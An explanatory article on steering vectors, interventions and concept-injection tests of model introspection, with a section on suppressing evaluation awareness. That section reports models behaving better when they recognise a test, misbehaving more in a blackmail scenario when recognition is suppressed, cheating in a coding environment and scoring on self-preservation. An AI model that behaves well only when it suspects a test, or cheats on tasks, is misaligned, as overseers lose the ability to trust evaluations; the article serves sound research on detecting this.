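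Results varied even more between datasets. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the share of examples that steering moved the wrong way ranged from 3% to 50% across individual datasets. On the six datasets where steering worked best, it raised the average logit difference by 2.12 to 3.15 but still moved about 10% to 23% of examples the wrong way. On the six where it worked worst, it moved around half of the examples the wrong way.

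Much of this variation can be predicted from the examples used to build the vector. Each pair of contrasting examples has its own difference in activations. If these differences all point in roughly the same direction, their average represents them well and steering tends to work. If half of the pairs differ by (3, 0) and the other half by (0, 3), the average is (1.5, 1.5), which matches neither group. The 2025 study found that the typical similarity between the directions predicts both the size of the steering effect and how often it is the opposite of what was intended.

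In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues compared prompting with steering as ways to make two Gemma models write about a given concept, and prompting beat every steering method they tried. A prompt is therefore usually the better starting point for anyone who only wants a certain behaviour. Steering is still useful in experiments because it changes only the activations and leaves the input text the same. It can also suppress a pattern that a prompt can't easily remove. For instance, telling a suspicious model "this is not a test" may well make it more suspicious.

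### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

Developers check how models behave in staged scenarios such as the blackmail one. If a model recognises a scenario as a test, it may behave well for that reason and behave differently in real use. Developers call this recognition evaluation awareness. To find out whether good conduct depends on it, they can steer against it:

1. Build a vector by contrasting prompts that look like tests with prompts that look like real use, or take features related to testing from a sparse autoencoder.
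2. Subtract the vector while the model goes through the safety tests.
3. Check that the model mentions being tested less often.
4. Compare its rate of misconduct with the rate in unsteered runs.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model's 2025 safety report, includes an experiment of this kind. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features such as one for "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training and were active when the model read the blackmail emails. When Anthropic suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and sometimes misbehaved more. At least some of its good conduct in tests therefore depended on these features.

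Anthropic has repeated the experiment on later models. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* describes the result for that model, and thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the card for Opus 4.6. The last row of the table comes from the Claude Opus 4.7 card, published in 2026.

| Model | Effect of suppressing test recognition |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More misconduct in some cases |
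| Claude Opus 4.5 | Little effect on misconduct |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Modestly more cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, limited effects otherwise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A slightly larger effect on deception and important omissions than in earlier models, but still modest |

Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 4.6 card that an increase in misconduct when the vector is suppressed has two possible explanations. The model may behave worse in real use, where it doesn't suspect a test. Alternatively, checking whether a request is genuine may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse, and suppressing the vector would then have disabled a safeguard that normally also works with real users. The vector's label is again in doubt, because "this is a test" and "this person is trying to trick me" may share a direction.

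If steering against test recognition leaves misconduct unchanged, the model's conduct may not depend on recognising tests, or the steering may not have removed the recognition. In Opus 4.5, steering reduced mentions of testing but didn't eliminate them. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* suggests trying to bring mentions to zero, perhaps by steering at several layers instead of only the middle one. A commenter replied that even zero mentions might show only that the model had stopped talking about tests. The author expects spoken and unspoken recognition to fall together, especially if the vector comes from contrasting prompts rather than from examples of the model saying that it is being tested. The evidence is mixed, and according to thezvi's account of the Opus 4.6 card, steering reduced spoken recognition without much affecting the unspoken kind.

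A model might also notice the steering itself. Nobody steers a model this way in ordinary conversations, so if the model detected the change, steering meant to hide the test would give it a new reason to think it was in an experiment. Jack Lindsey's concept-injection experiments test whether models can detect such changes at all.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) partly addresses the concern that a model might take steering as a sign of an evaluation. The researchers trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when it thought it was being evaluated and to leave them out otherwise. Steering the model towards "real use" reduced the type hints. If it had taken the steering as a sign of an evaluation, it should have kept adding them. This is reassuring about the method, but a model with a simple trained habit may be less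 likely to detect an intervention than a more capable one. Developers could learn more by adding unrelated vectors of the same size during the safety tests. If those also changed the model's behaviour, something other than the loss of test recognition would be responsible.

### Why the direction of the effect varies

Steering a model towards test recognition can change its behaviour even when steering away from it has little effect. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tried both on Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. Suppressing recognition left the model's self-preservation score nearly unchanged. Strengthening it lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9% and raised the share of answers with words that suggest awareness of a test from 0.8% to 5.2%. Recognising a test is therefore enough to change this model's behaviour, but its ordinary score doesn't seem to depend on recognition.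 There was probably little recognition to suppress, since only 0.8% of answers contained such words before steering.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites 2025 work in which steering models' recognition that they were being evaluated changed their safety-related behaviour by different amounts, and in different directions, depending on the model.

A possible reason is that models differ in what they think a test is for. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. When the models correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about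 resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text, which would be a reason to ignore a warning, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time. These are correlations, and the test only approximately matched real use. But they suggest that a single vector for "recognises a test" is too coarse, because the same recognition can lead to opposite behaviour.

### The newest models

Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely separate evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did.

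cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for giving little or no estimate of how this suspicion changes the model's behaviour. The card does report that in 43% of audit transcripts, a judge with access to evidence from the model's internals linked its recognition of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. This figure doesn't reveal whether the choices became better or worse, which is what a comparison of steered and unsteered runs could help to establish.

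A small prompting experiment suggests that the effect could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a programming environment with a tempting opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. In Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. It also tested only the effect of increasing the model's suspicion of a test, not of reducing it. Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in some runs without the added line, so its cheating rate with no suspicion could be higher than 34%.

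## Interventions that change more than the intended variable

When researchers add an "ocean" vector to a model and the model writes about ships, they usually attribute the text to the ocean concept. This inference is justified only if the intervention changed the model's representation of the ocean and affected the text in no other way.

### What a clean intervention requires

The philosopher James Woodward set out the requirements in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Suppose researchers want to know whether X (the amount of ocean-related information in the residual stream) affects Y (what the model writes). In simplified form, a clean intervention meets four conditions:

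1. It changes X.
2. It alone fixes the value of X, overriding X's usual causes.
3. It affects Y only through X.
4. It is uncorrelated with any cause of Y that doesn't work through X.

A drug trial without a placebo breaks condition 3. Taking a pill delivers the drug but also makes patients expect to feel better, and that expectation may relieve their pain.

Condition 4 is easy to meet in a language model, because researchers decide which runs to alter and can compare each with an unaltered run on the same text. Steering violates condition 2 because it adds to the value the model has already computed, but comparing the steered and unaltered runs still measures the effect of the addition. Most problems arise with condition 3. Experiments on self-reports can violate it through causal bypassing, in which an intervention produces an accurate report by a route that doesn't pass through the reported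 state.

Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it directly changes variables other than its target. Changes that the target itself causes don't count. For example, if ablating an attention head changes a later head's output, that change is part of the first head's total effect.

Neuroscientists have the same problem, because brain regions are densely connected. As Catani noted, current spreads through the network connected to the electrode. Silencing a region can also disturb regions connected to it, as Timothy Otchy and colleagues showed in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015). When they briefly silenced the region Nif in songbirds, the birds' courtship songs broke down. Yet birds whose Nif was permanently destroyed recovered their songs within days, so Nif isn't essential for singing. The brief silencing had disturbed HVC, a song region that receives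 signals from Nif, and HVC needed a few days to settle after the lesion. A model with fixed weights can't recover over time like this, so researchers need other ways to detect such side effects.

### Activations the model never produces itself

An altered activation may not match anything the model computes from real text. The later layers may then respond in ways they never do in ordinary runs.

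Suppose a model's activations for one kind of input fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but copying the first entry of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that swapping entries between enough pairs of activations must eventually produce a point outside the region the activations fill, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

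They also found abnormal activations in practice with three common methods: adding the difference between two averages, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses training to find a direction that changes the output as intended when researchers patch it. These findings qualify a recommendation by Hanna and colleagues, who prefer activation patching to zero or mean ablation because it avoids abnormal values. The model really did produce a component's whole output on another prompt, but swapping in only part of that output can create a combination that never occurs.

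Abnormal activations do not undermine a claim about the output if later layers ignore the abnormal part. To show how they can mislead, Grant and colleagues built a small network that adds up the outputs of three units and classifies its input as A if the sum is above zero. They computed the steering vector by subtracting the average of two class B activations from the average of two class A activations.

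| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector turns both B activations into A, as intended, but in the first case it does so only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. An experimenter who looked only at the classification would conclude that steering had reproduced the network's normal way of recognising A.

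An abnormal activation can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, to the network, along with a separate context input that can trigger it. In ordinary runs, the context input can't trigger C at any value below 1, but after steering, any value above 0.75 triggers it. Tests that use only values of 0.75 or less would miss this side effect.

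One test for an abnormal activation is to look for active units that are silent in natural runs. Another is to move the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural ones and see whether the effect remains. In the small network the effect disappears, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that the abnormal part of the activation caused it. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the nearest mixture is the average of the two A activations, and the network doesn't classify that average as A either.

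*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, automates a check of this kind. It records a component's activations on ordinary inputs and calculates how far an altered activation lies from their average, relative to their normal spread. For a single number that averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 6.5 has a distance of 3. The library flags distances above 2, and labels a flagged change harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in the output. A limit of 2 is too low for activations with many entries, because even ordinary ones lie far from the average (typically about 45 for 2,048 entries), so researchers should set the limit using unaltered runs. A successful intervention would also produce a large effect, so passing the 10% threshold does not by itself show that a flagged change is harmful.

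Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by adding a penalty to DAS for moving activations away from natural ones with the same intended content. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty made the altered activations more natural without reducing accuracy. On artificial data, directions that produced more natural activations also tended to work better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues stress that smaller departures from natural activations reduce but don't remove the risk of activating silent units.

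### Concept vectors that carry more than the concept

Even a vector that keeps activations within their normal range may change more than the intended concept. Suppose the first entry of the residual stream represents the ocean and the second represents a poetic tone. The ocean texts used to build the vector are mostly poetic, with a mean activation of (4, 3), while the neutral texts are matter-of-fact, with a mean of (1, 0). Subtracting the neutral mean from the ocean mean gives an "ocean" vector of (3, 3), and adding it makes the model's writing more poetic as well as more nautical. If the model then reports feeling calm, the poetic tone may be responsible.

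The best remedy is to match the texts. Poetic texts about other subjects might average (1, 3), and subtracting these gives (3, 0). If matched texts aren't available, researchers can build a separate vector for tone and remove the part of the ocean vector that points the same way. Sofroniew and colleagues did something similar when they removed the main directions of emotionally neutral text from their emotion vectors. Researchers can also steer with the tone vector alone to see whether it has the same effect as the ocean vector. These methods cover only the correlated features that researchers think of.

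*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* links successful steering to agreement between text pairs, but this agreement doesn't rule out unintended features. If every ocean text is poetic and every neutral text is plain, the differences between them will agree closely and all of them will include tone.

### Dormant pathways

Patching a direction can also create a route to the output that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden units:

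*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*

output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

The number reaches the output only through *h*₃. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

Now suppose researchers patch from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1, along the direction that weights *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally. Their sum is 5 in the first run and 1 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each unit. The activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching *h*₃ would produce the same output, but *h*₃ hasn't changed here. The patch takes its information from the disconnected unit, *h*₁, and affects the output through the dormant unit, *h*₂.

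Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the prompts about Mary and John. The model represents which name came first, and earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to this. They used DAS to search for a direction in that MLP, and another in the residual stream, that would make the model predict the wrong name. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on later computation. In the table, 100% means the patch eliminated the model's preference for the correct name, and a higher figure means it reversed the preference.

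| What researchers patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the residual-stream direction's. Patching the whole MLP activation didn't weaken the preference at all. Both results suggest that the patch along the MLP direction created a signal instead of changing one that the layer normally sends. Two signals in the layer might instead normally cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely.

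Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test would also reject *h*₃, the obviously correct direction in the three-unit network. They split *h*₃ into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). In their calculation, patching the connected part changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the full change.

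This calculation depends on the length of the connected part, which is less than half as long as the original direction. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Rescaling the connected part to that length changes the output to 5, so *h*₃ passes the test. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but in this network rescaling removes the objection. The misleading direction also passes, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. The example therefore can't show whether the test works in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

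Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. The main measure can also exaggerate small effects. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25%, it removes about half of the preference without changing the answer. GPT-2, however, started with odds of roughly 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name, so its result wasn't exaggerated in this way. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the measure in their original paper, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that removes almost half of the preference matters even if the answer stays the same. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, for training and testing each direction on the same single pair of facts.

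They reject the word "illusion" because the patch does control the output, and they think it shows something about how the network represents information. The disagreement is partly about the patch's purpose. A patch that works on new prompts is enough for controlling the model. To claim that the model normally uses the direction, researchers should also patch the whole component and test the direction without its disconnected part.

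### Several explanations for the same results

The result of an intervention can be exactly what one hypothesis predicts and still fit many others. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

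They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each had 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates such as AND and OR. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where interventions had exactly the effects that one of the algorithms predicted. They found 159 such places, including some for each algorithm.

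When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the decline stopped after four gates. Language models learn many tasks, which may reduce the number for them too, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects multiple interpretations to disappear at scale needs to show why.

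Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a version of the problem in real language models. In their copying task, a model reads "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, so the differences don't necessarily indicate separate mechanisms. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

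Repeated searches gave different circuits even when the tokens were equally common. Makou and colleagues suggest that when several connections can do the same job, small differences in the data determine which ones the search keeps.

Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its chosen components, including connections that the search rejected. In one experiment, doing so raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen connections.

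Different circuits sometimes reflect different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on variants of one task can overlap little and perform poorly on each other's variants. Both studies tested each circuit on the inputs used to find the others. Makou and colleagues also confirmed that their method could detect a real difference by applying it to small transformers they had trained to follow two separate rules.

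Steering vectors have the same weakness. If later layers ignore the second entry of the residual stream, adding (3, 0) and adding (3, 5) have identical effects, so measuring the output can't show which vector represents the concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that vectors pointing in clearly different directions, including some from different extraction methods, changed behaviour in the same way across varied prompts. Steering still worked, but that didn't show what any one vector represented. The study leaves open whether further requirements, such as sparsity, could single out one vector.

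Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model, since any of them will do. It matters when researchers claim to have found where a model stores a concept.

### Dropping garbled trials

Strong steering often produces garbled replies, which researchers usually discard before calculating a result. Suppose they run 100 steered trials, discard 40 garbled replies, and find the effect in 12 of the remaining 60. They would report a rate of 20%, although the effect appeared in only 12% of all trials.

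Both figures are correct, but 12% is the share of all replies that were usable and showed the effect, while 20% is the share of usable replies that showed it. If no reply had been garbled, the effect could have appeared in anywhere from 12% of replies, if none of the 40 garbled ones would have shown it, to 52%, if all of them would have.

Dropping trials also undermines comparisons, because the intervention affects which trials remain. Statisticians call this selection after treatment. For example, a less disruptive random vector might garble only 10 replies, so fewer of its trials would be dropped.

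| Vector | Trials | Garbled | Effect seen | Rate among kept replies | Rate among all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 100 | 40 | 12 | 20% | 12% |
| Random | 100 | 10 | 12 | 13% | 12% |

The two vectors produced the effect equally often, but the concept vector garbled more replies, so its success rate looks higher when garbled replies are excluded. The remaining replies may also come from prompts on which steering had an unusually weak effect, so they aren't a fair sample of steered runs. Researchers should therefore report the number of garbled replies for every condition, and the success rate with and without them.

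In a large concept-injection experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, Lederman and Mahowald (2026, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*) calculated their rates from coherent replies only, including those in which the model denied having mental states. This is sensible because a garbled reply doesn't show whether the model noticed an injection. But at some layers they accepted injection strengths at which as few as 5% of replies were coherent. With 821 concepts, a rate at that limit would be based on about 41 replies.

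Lederman and Mahowald also left some injection strengths out of Llama's main results. They tested strengths from 3 to 11 and kept only 7 to 10, which met the 5% limit and at which the model detected injections in at least 25% of coherent replies at the best layer. Because the 25% rule selects strengths by their detection rate, it raises the reported average. They state the rule and publish the low-strength results in an appendix.

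### Reporting the best layer and strength

A similar bias arises when researchers try many settings and report the best one. Lederman and Mahowald tested Qwen at 15 layers and 5 strengths, or 75 settings. Suppose a smaller study tried 75 settings with 50 trials each, and the true rate was 10% at every setting. In more than four out of five such studies, the best setting would show a rate of at least 20% by chance.

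In Qwen, the detection rate averaged over strengths ranged from 3.6% at layer 80 to 53.9% at layer 30. With 821 trials per setting, chance can't explain the differences. The 53.9% applies only to injections at layer 30, so quoting it alone as Qwen's general ability to detect injections would be overgeneralising.

### Controls and what they leave open

A norm-matched random vector has the same length as the concept vector but points in a random direction. If it has the same effect, the concept isn't needed to explain the result. But it may have no effect just because later layers mostly ignore random directions. In a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions, a random vector of length 10 typically has a component of only about 0.2 along any particular direction, so it may disturb the model far less than a concept vector of equal length. Researchers can make the comparison fairer by drawing random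 vectors that vary in the same way as real activations, or by matching the two vectors on how often they garble the replies.

Vectors for other concepts are a stricter control, because the model is more likely to respond to them. If "ocean", "bread" and "trumpet" all make the model say it is calm, the concept of the ocean isn't the cause. If only "ocean" does, the effect is specific to that vector, but it could still come from the tone of the texts used to build it. Vectors built with the same neutral texts also share whatever distinguishes those texts from the concept texts. Subtracting the average of all the concept vectors removes this shared part.

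Researchers can build the injected vector by several methods, such as averaging activations or using a sparse autoencoder. An effect that appears with only one method may be an artifact of that method. Agreement between methods makes the result more robust, but methods applied to the same texts can pick up the same unwanted feature. Agreement also doesn't show that the vectors match the model's own representation, since different vectors can have the same effect.

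To address the bias from choosing the best result, researchers choose the layer and strength using one set of concepts and prompts, then measure the effect once on another set. This gives a fair estimate for the chosen setting. It doesn't correct for dropping garbled replies, since researchers will drop them from the second set too, or for an unwanted feature such as tone, which will raise the rate in both sets.

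## Concept injection as a test of self-reports

Language models could learn to describe an inner life from human writing alone, so conversation can't show whether a model is introspecting or making up its answer. With concept injection, researchers put the model in a known state and check its answer against that state. For example, they can add a concept vector for the ocean, ask the model whether it notices anything, and compare its answer with the one it gives when they inject nothing.

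Jack Lindsey introduced this test in October 2025. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports four experiments on nine released Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" versions, which Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests, and base models, which had only been pretrained.

### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

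1. **Accuracy:** the description is correct. A model fails this criterion when it claims to know something that it doesn't know.
2. **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it learned the phrase in training and would use it whatever was happening inside it.
3. **Internality:** the state affects the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written. The version of Claude that Anthropic steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge fails this criterion. According to Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), it didn't seem aware of its obsession until it had repeatedly mentioned the bridge, and by then any reader could have noticed.
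4. **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers that it is in the state before or while describing it. This requires a second-order representation, such as "a thought about love" and not only "love". Suppose researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It starts with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the push then supplies "love". The answer is correct and depends on the state, but the model may never have represented the fact that it was thinking about love.

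The fourth criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey says that he has only indirect evidence for it. He asks questions that the model can't answer correctly just by naming the injected concept. Injecting "love" can easily make the model say "love", but it is less clear how it could make the model say "yes" when asked whether it detects an injected thought. To answer correctly, the model seems to need some information about its own state, even if only that something is unusual. This reasoning fails if the vector makes "yes" more likely in some other way, so the argument depends heavily on the controls.

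### Detecting and naming an injected concept

Lindsey built concept vectors for 50 words, including "dust", "trumpets", "poetry" and "bread". For each word, he gave the model a request such as "Tell me about dust" and recorded the activation at the last token before its reply. He then subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. Because the model is about to write about dust when the activation is recorded, the vector may represent both the concept of dust and a readiness to talk about it.

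In the prompt, a researcher tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. He then asks: "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection starts at the blank line just before the trial begins and continues to the end of the reply, so it doesn't affect how the model reads the explanation but does influence every word the model writes. Lindsey considers detecting the injection more interesting than identifying the concept, because steering usually makes a model talk about the concept anyway.

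Lindsey tried four injection strengths (1, 2, 4 and 8) at layers spread through each model, with 50 trials for each combination. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, report an injected thought, name the right concept or a closely related one, and not mention the concept before reporting the injection. The last condition protects internality, because a model that has already written "amphitheaters" for no reason could infer the injection from its own text. The judge's instructions, printed in full in the original version of the study (Lindsey, 2025), also exclude replies in which the model denies having thoughts.

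These instructions are looser than the four criteria in one respect, because they list "I find myself being drawn to the idea of", followed by the concept, as an acceptable reply. A model could produce this sentence in the same way as "I am thinking about love", without having registered anything about its own state. The published success rates don't separate such replies from clearer reports of an injection.

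Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at strength 2 and at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. In one success, it reported a sudden awareness of constellations, specifically Orion and the Big Dipper. In another, it said that "dust" felt artificially prominent. The experiment can confirm only that the model detected an injection and named the concept. Even in a successful reply, the model may have invented its description of how the injection felt.

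The table compares this result with four controls on the same model.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Concept vector at the best layer and strength | About 20% detected and named |
| Nothing injected | No false positives in 100 trials |
| Random vector as long as a concept vector at strength 8 | Detected in 9 of 100 trials |
| Concept vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions | No increase in "yes" answers |
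| Changed prompt that invites the model to discuss any concept | 18% detected, out of 50 trials |

Lindsey reports no false positives for any of the released models, which rules out the possibility that Opus 4.1 claims to detect a thought on a fifth of all trials, whether or not a concept was injected. With no false positives in 100 trials, the true false-positive rate is unlikely to be above about 3%.

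Injecting random vectors tests whether any large disturbance would lead the model to report an injected concept. The model detected random vectors only when they were at least four times as long as a concept vector at strength 2, and rarely even then. The vector's direction therefore matters as well as its length, although later layers may mostly ignore random directions.

Lindsey also injected the negatives of the concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning. At strength 4, these made the model report an injection about as often as the concept vectors did, but the words it then named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. The model can apparently detect a change and then make up what it was. Success at detecting an injection is therefore weak evidence that the model can identify the injected concept, and vice versa.

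The 20 unrelated questions test whether the vectors make the model agree with everything. They include whether humans can breathe underwater and whether the model gets tired, and the correct answer is always no. The result counts against a general bias towards "yes", but not against one that affects only questions the model is unsure about.

The changed prompt tests whether the model claims to detect a thought about bread only because the vector makes it more likely to talk about bread. The new wording ended with "If not, tell me about a concept of your choice", which let the model talk about bread whether or not it claimed to detect anything. The detection rate stayed about the same. This also gives some reassurance about the original 20%, which comes from only 50 trials at the best of many settings and could have been inflated by the choice of setting.

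### When detection fails

Opus 4.1 failed on most trials, and how it failed depended partly on injection strength. At low strengths, it usually reported no injected thought. Sometimes the injected concept still appeared in the denial, as when an injection of "ocean" produced "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

At high strengths, the injected concept dominated the reply. With "dust" injected, the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one, and with "vegetables", it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Even stronger injections produced garbled text. Anthropic calls the range between too weak and too strong a "sweet spot", and Lindsey found that it differed between concepts. Injections in later layers often led the model to mention the concept without reporting an injection, or to report one only after mentioning the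 concept.

In a separate test with 50 concepts in each of five categories, Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but it also had some success with famous people, countries, concrete nouns and verbs.

The wording of the question also makes a large difference. When the prompt was only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept. When asked questions such as "What are you thinking about?", Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 mentioned the concept more often than the other models did. These answers are weaker evidence, however, because injection can produce them just by making the model more likely to say the word.

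Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in the study, had the highest success rates. This might suggest that the ability grows with general capability, but success and capability were not strongly related among the other models. Some helpful-only versions did better than the released versions, which were sometimes reluctant to discuss their internal states. Other helpful-only versions gave many false positives. The helpful-only version of Opus 4 most often claimed to detect "apple" or "elephant" when there was no injection.

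Base models also gave many false alarms, and none named injected concepts more often than it gave false alarms. Lindsey concludes that post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, is important for this ability. Base models may have given false alarms because they continue a text with whatever is likely to come next, and a story about a researcher who injects thoughts is likely to continue with somebody noticing one.

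Other researchers have tried the test on models with public weights. *Latent Introspection* (2026), for example, reports the same core result, finding that Qwen-32B can detect injected concepts.

### Telling an injected concept from the text

Since a concept vector comes from activations on text, injecting it might make the model act as though it had read the corresponding word. In his second experiment, Lindsey gave models a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and injected an unrelated concept, such as bread, only at the sentence's tokens. He asked the model in one run which word it thought about when it read the sentence, and in another run, with the same injection, he asked it to repeat the sentence.

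For the first question, a judge picked the word closest to the model's answer from a list of ten, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The repeated line had to match the original word for word. At suitable injection strengths, all the models answered both questions correctly far more often than chance, and Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best. The best layer for Opus 4.1 was again about two-thirds of the way through the model. The Opus models did much worse without the instruction "Answer immediately".

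This experiment tests accuracy and grounding, since the named word has to match the concept that Lindsey injected. It also gives some support for internality, because the model answers in at most five tokens and so has little of its own output from which to infer the concept. But it doesn't test for a metacognitive representation. The model has to answer with a word, and the vector may supply "bread" just as the earlier push supplied "love". The two answers also come from separate runs, so the task never requires the model to identify which concept was in the text and which was injected.

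*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that process images as well as text. In a single reply, the model had to name the main object in an image, say whether there was an injected thought, and name the thought. Only Gemma-3-27B reliably named injected concepts. In 34.7% of trials with a plain grey image, it detected and named the concept without also listing it as a visible object. It gave three false positives in 972 trials without an injection.

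The team also repeated the injections with a prompt that asked for the first word that came to mind and didn't mention injected thoughts. Gemma gave the exact concept word in 3.3% of these trials, compared with 31.3% when the prompt asked about injected thoughts. Ordinary steering towards the word therefore explains only a small part of the result.

Gemma was much worse at distinguishing the injected concept from the contents of the image. When the image showed an unrelated object, the 34.7% fell to 2.7%. When the team injected concepts at the image's token positions, using vectors built from pictures, the model listed the concept as a visible object in 47% to 49% of trials and reported an injection in at most 2%. These results come from one model and from images, so they don't contradict Lindsey's findings with text in Claude. But they show that a model can correctly name an injected concept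 and still give the wrong source for it.

### Accepting a planted word as intended

Developers can prefill a model's reply, meaning they write the start of it themselves. In his third experiment, Lindsey again asked the model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word. For a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, the prefilled answer was "bread". He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models usually replied that it was an accident.

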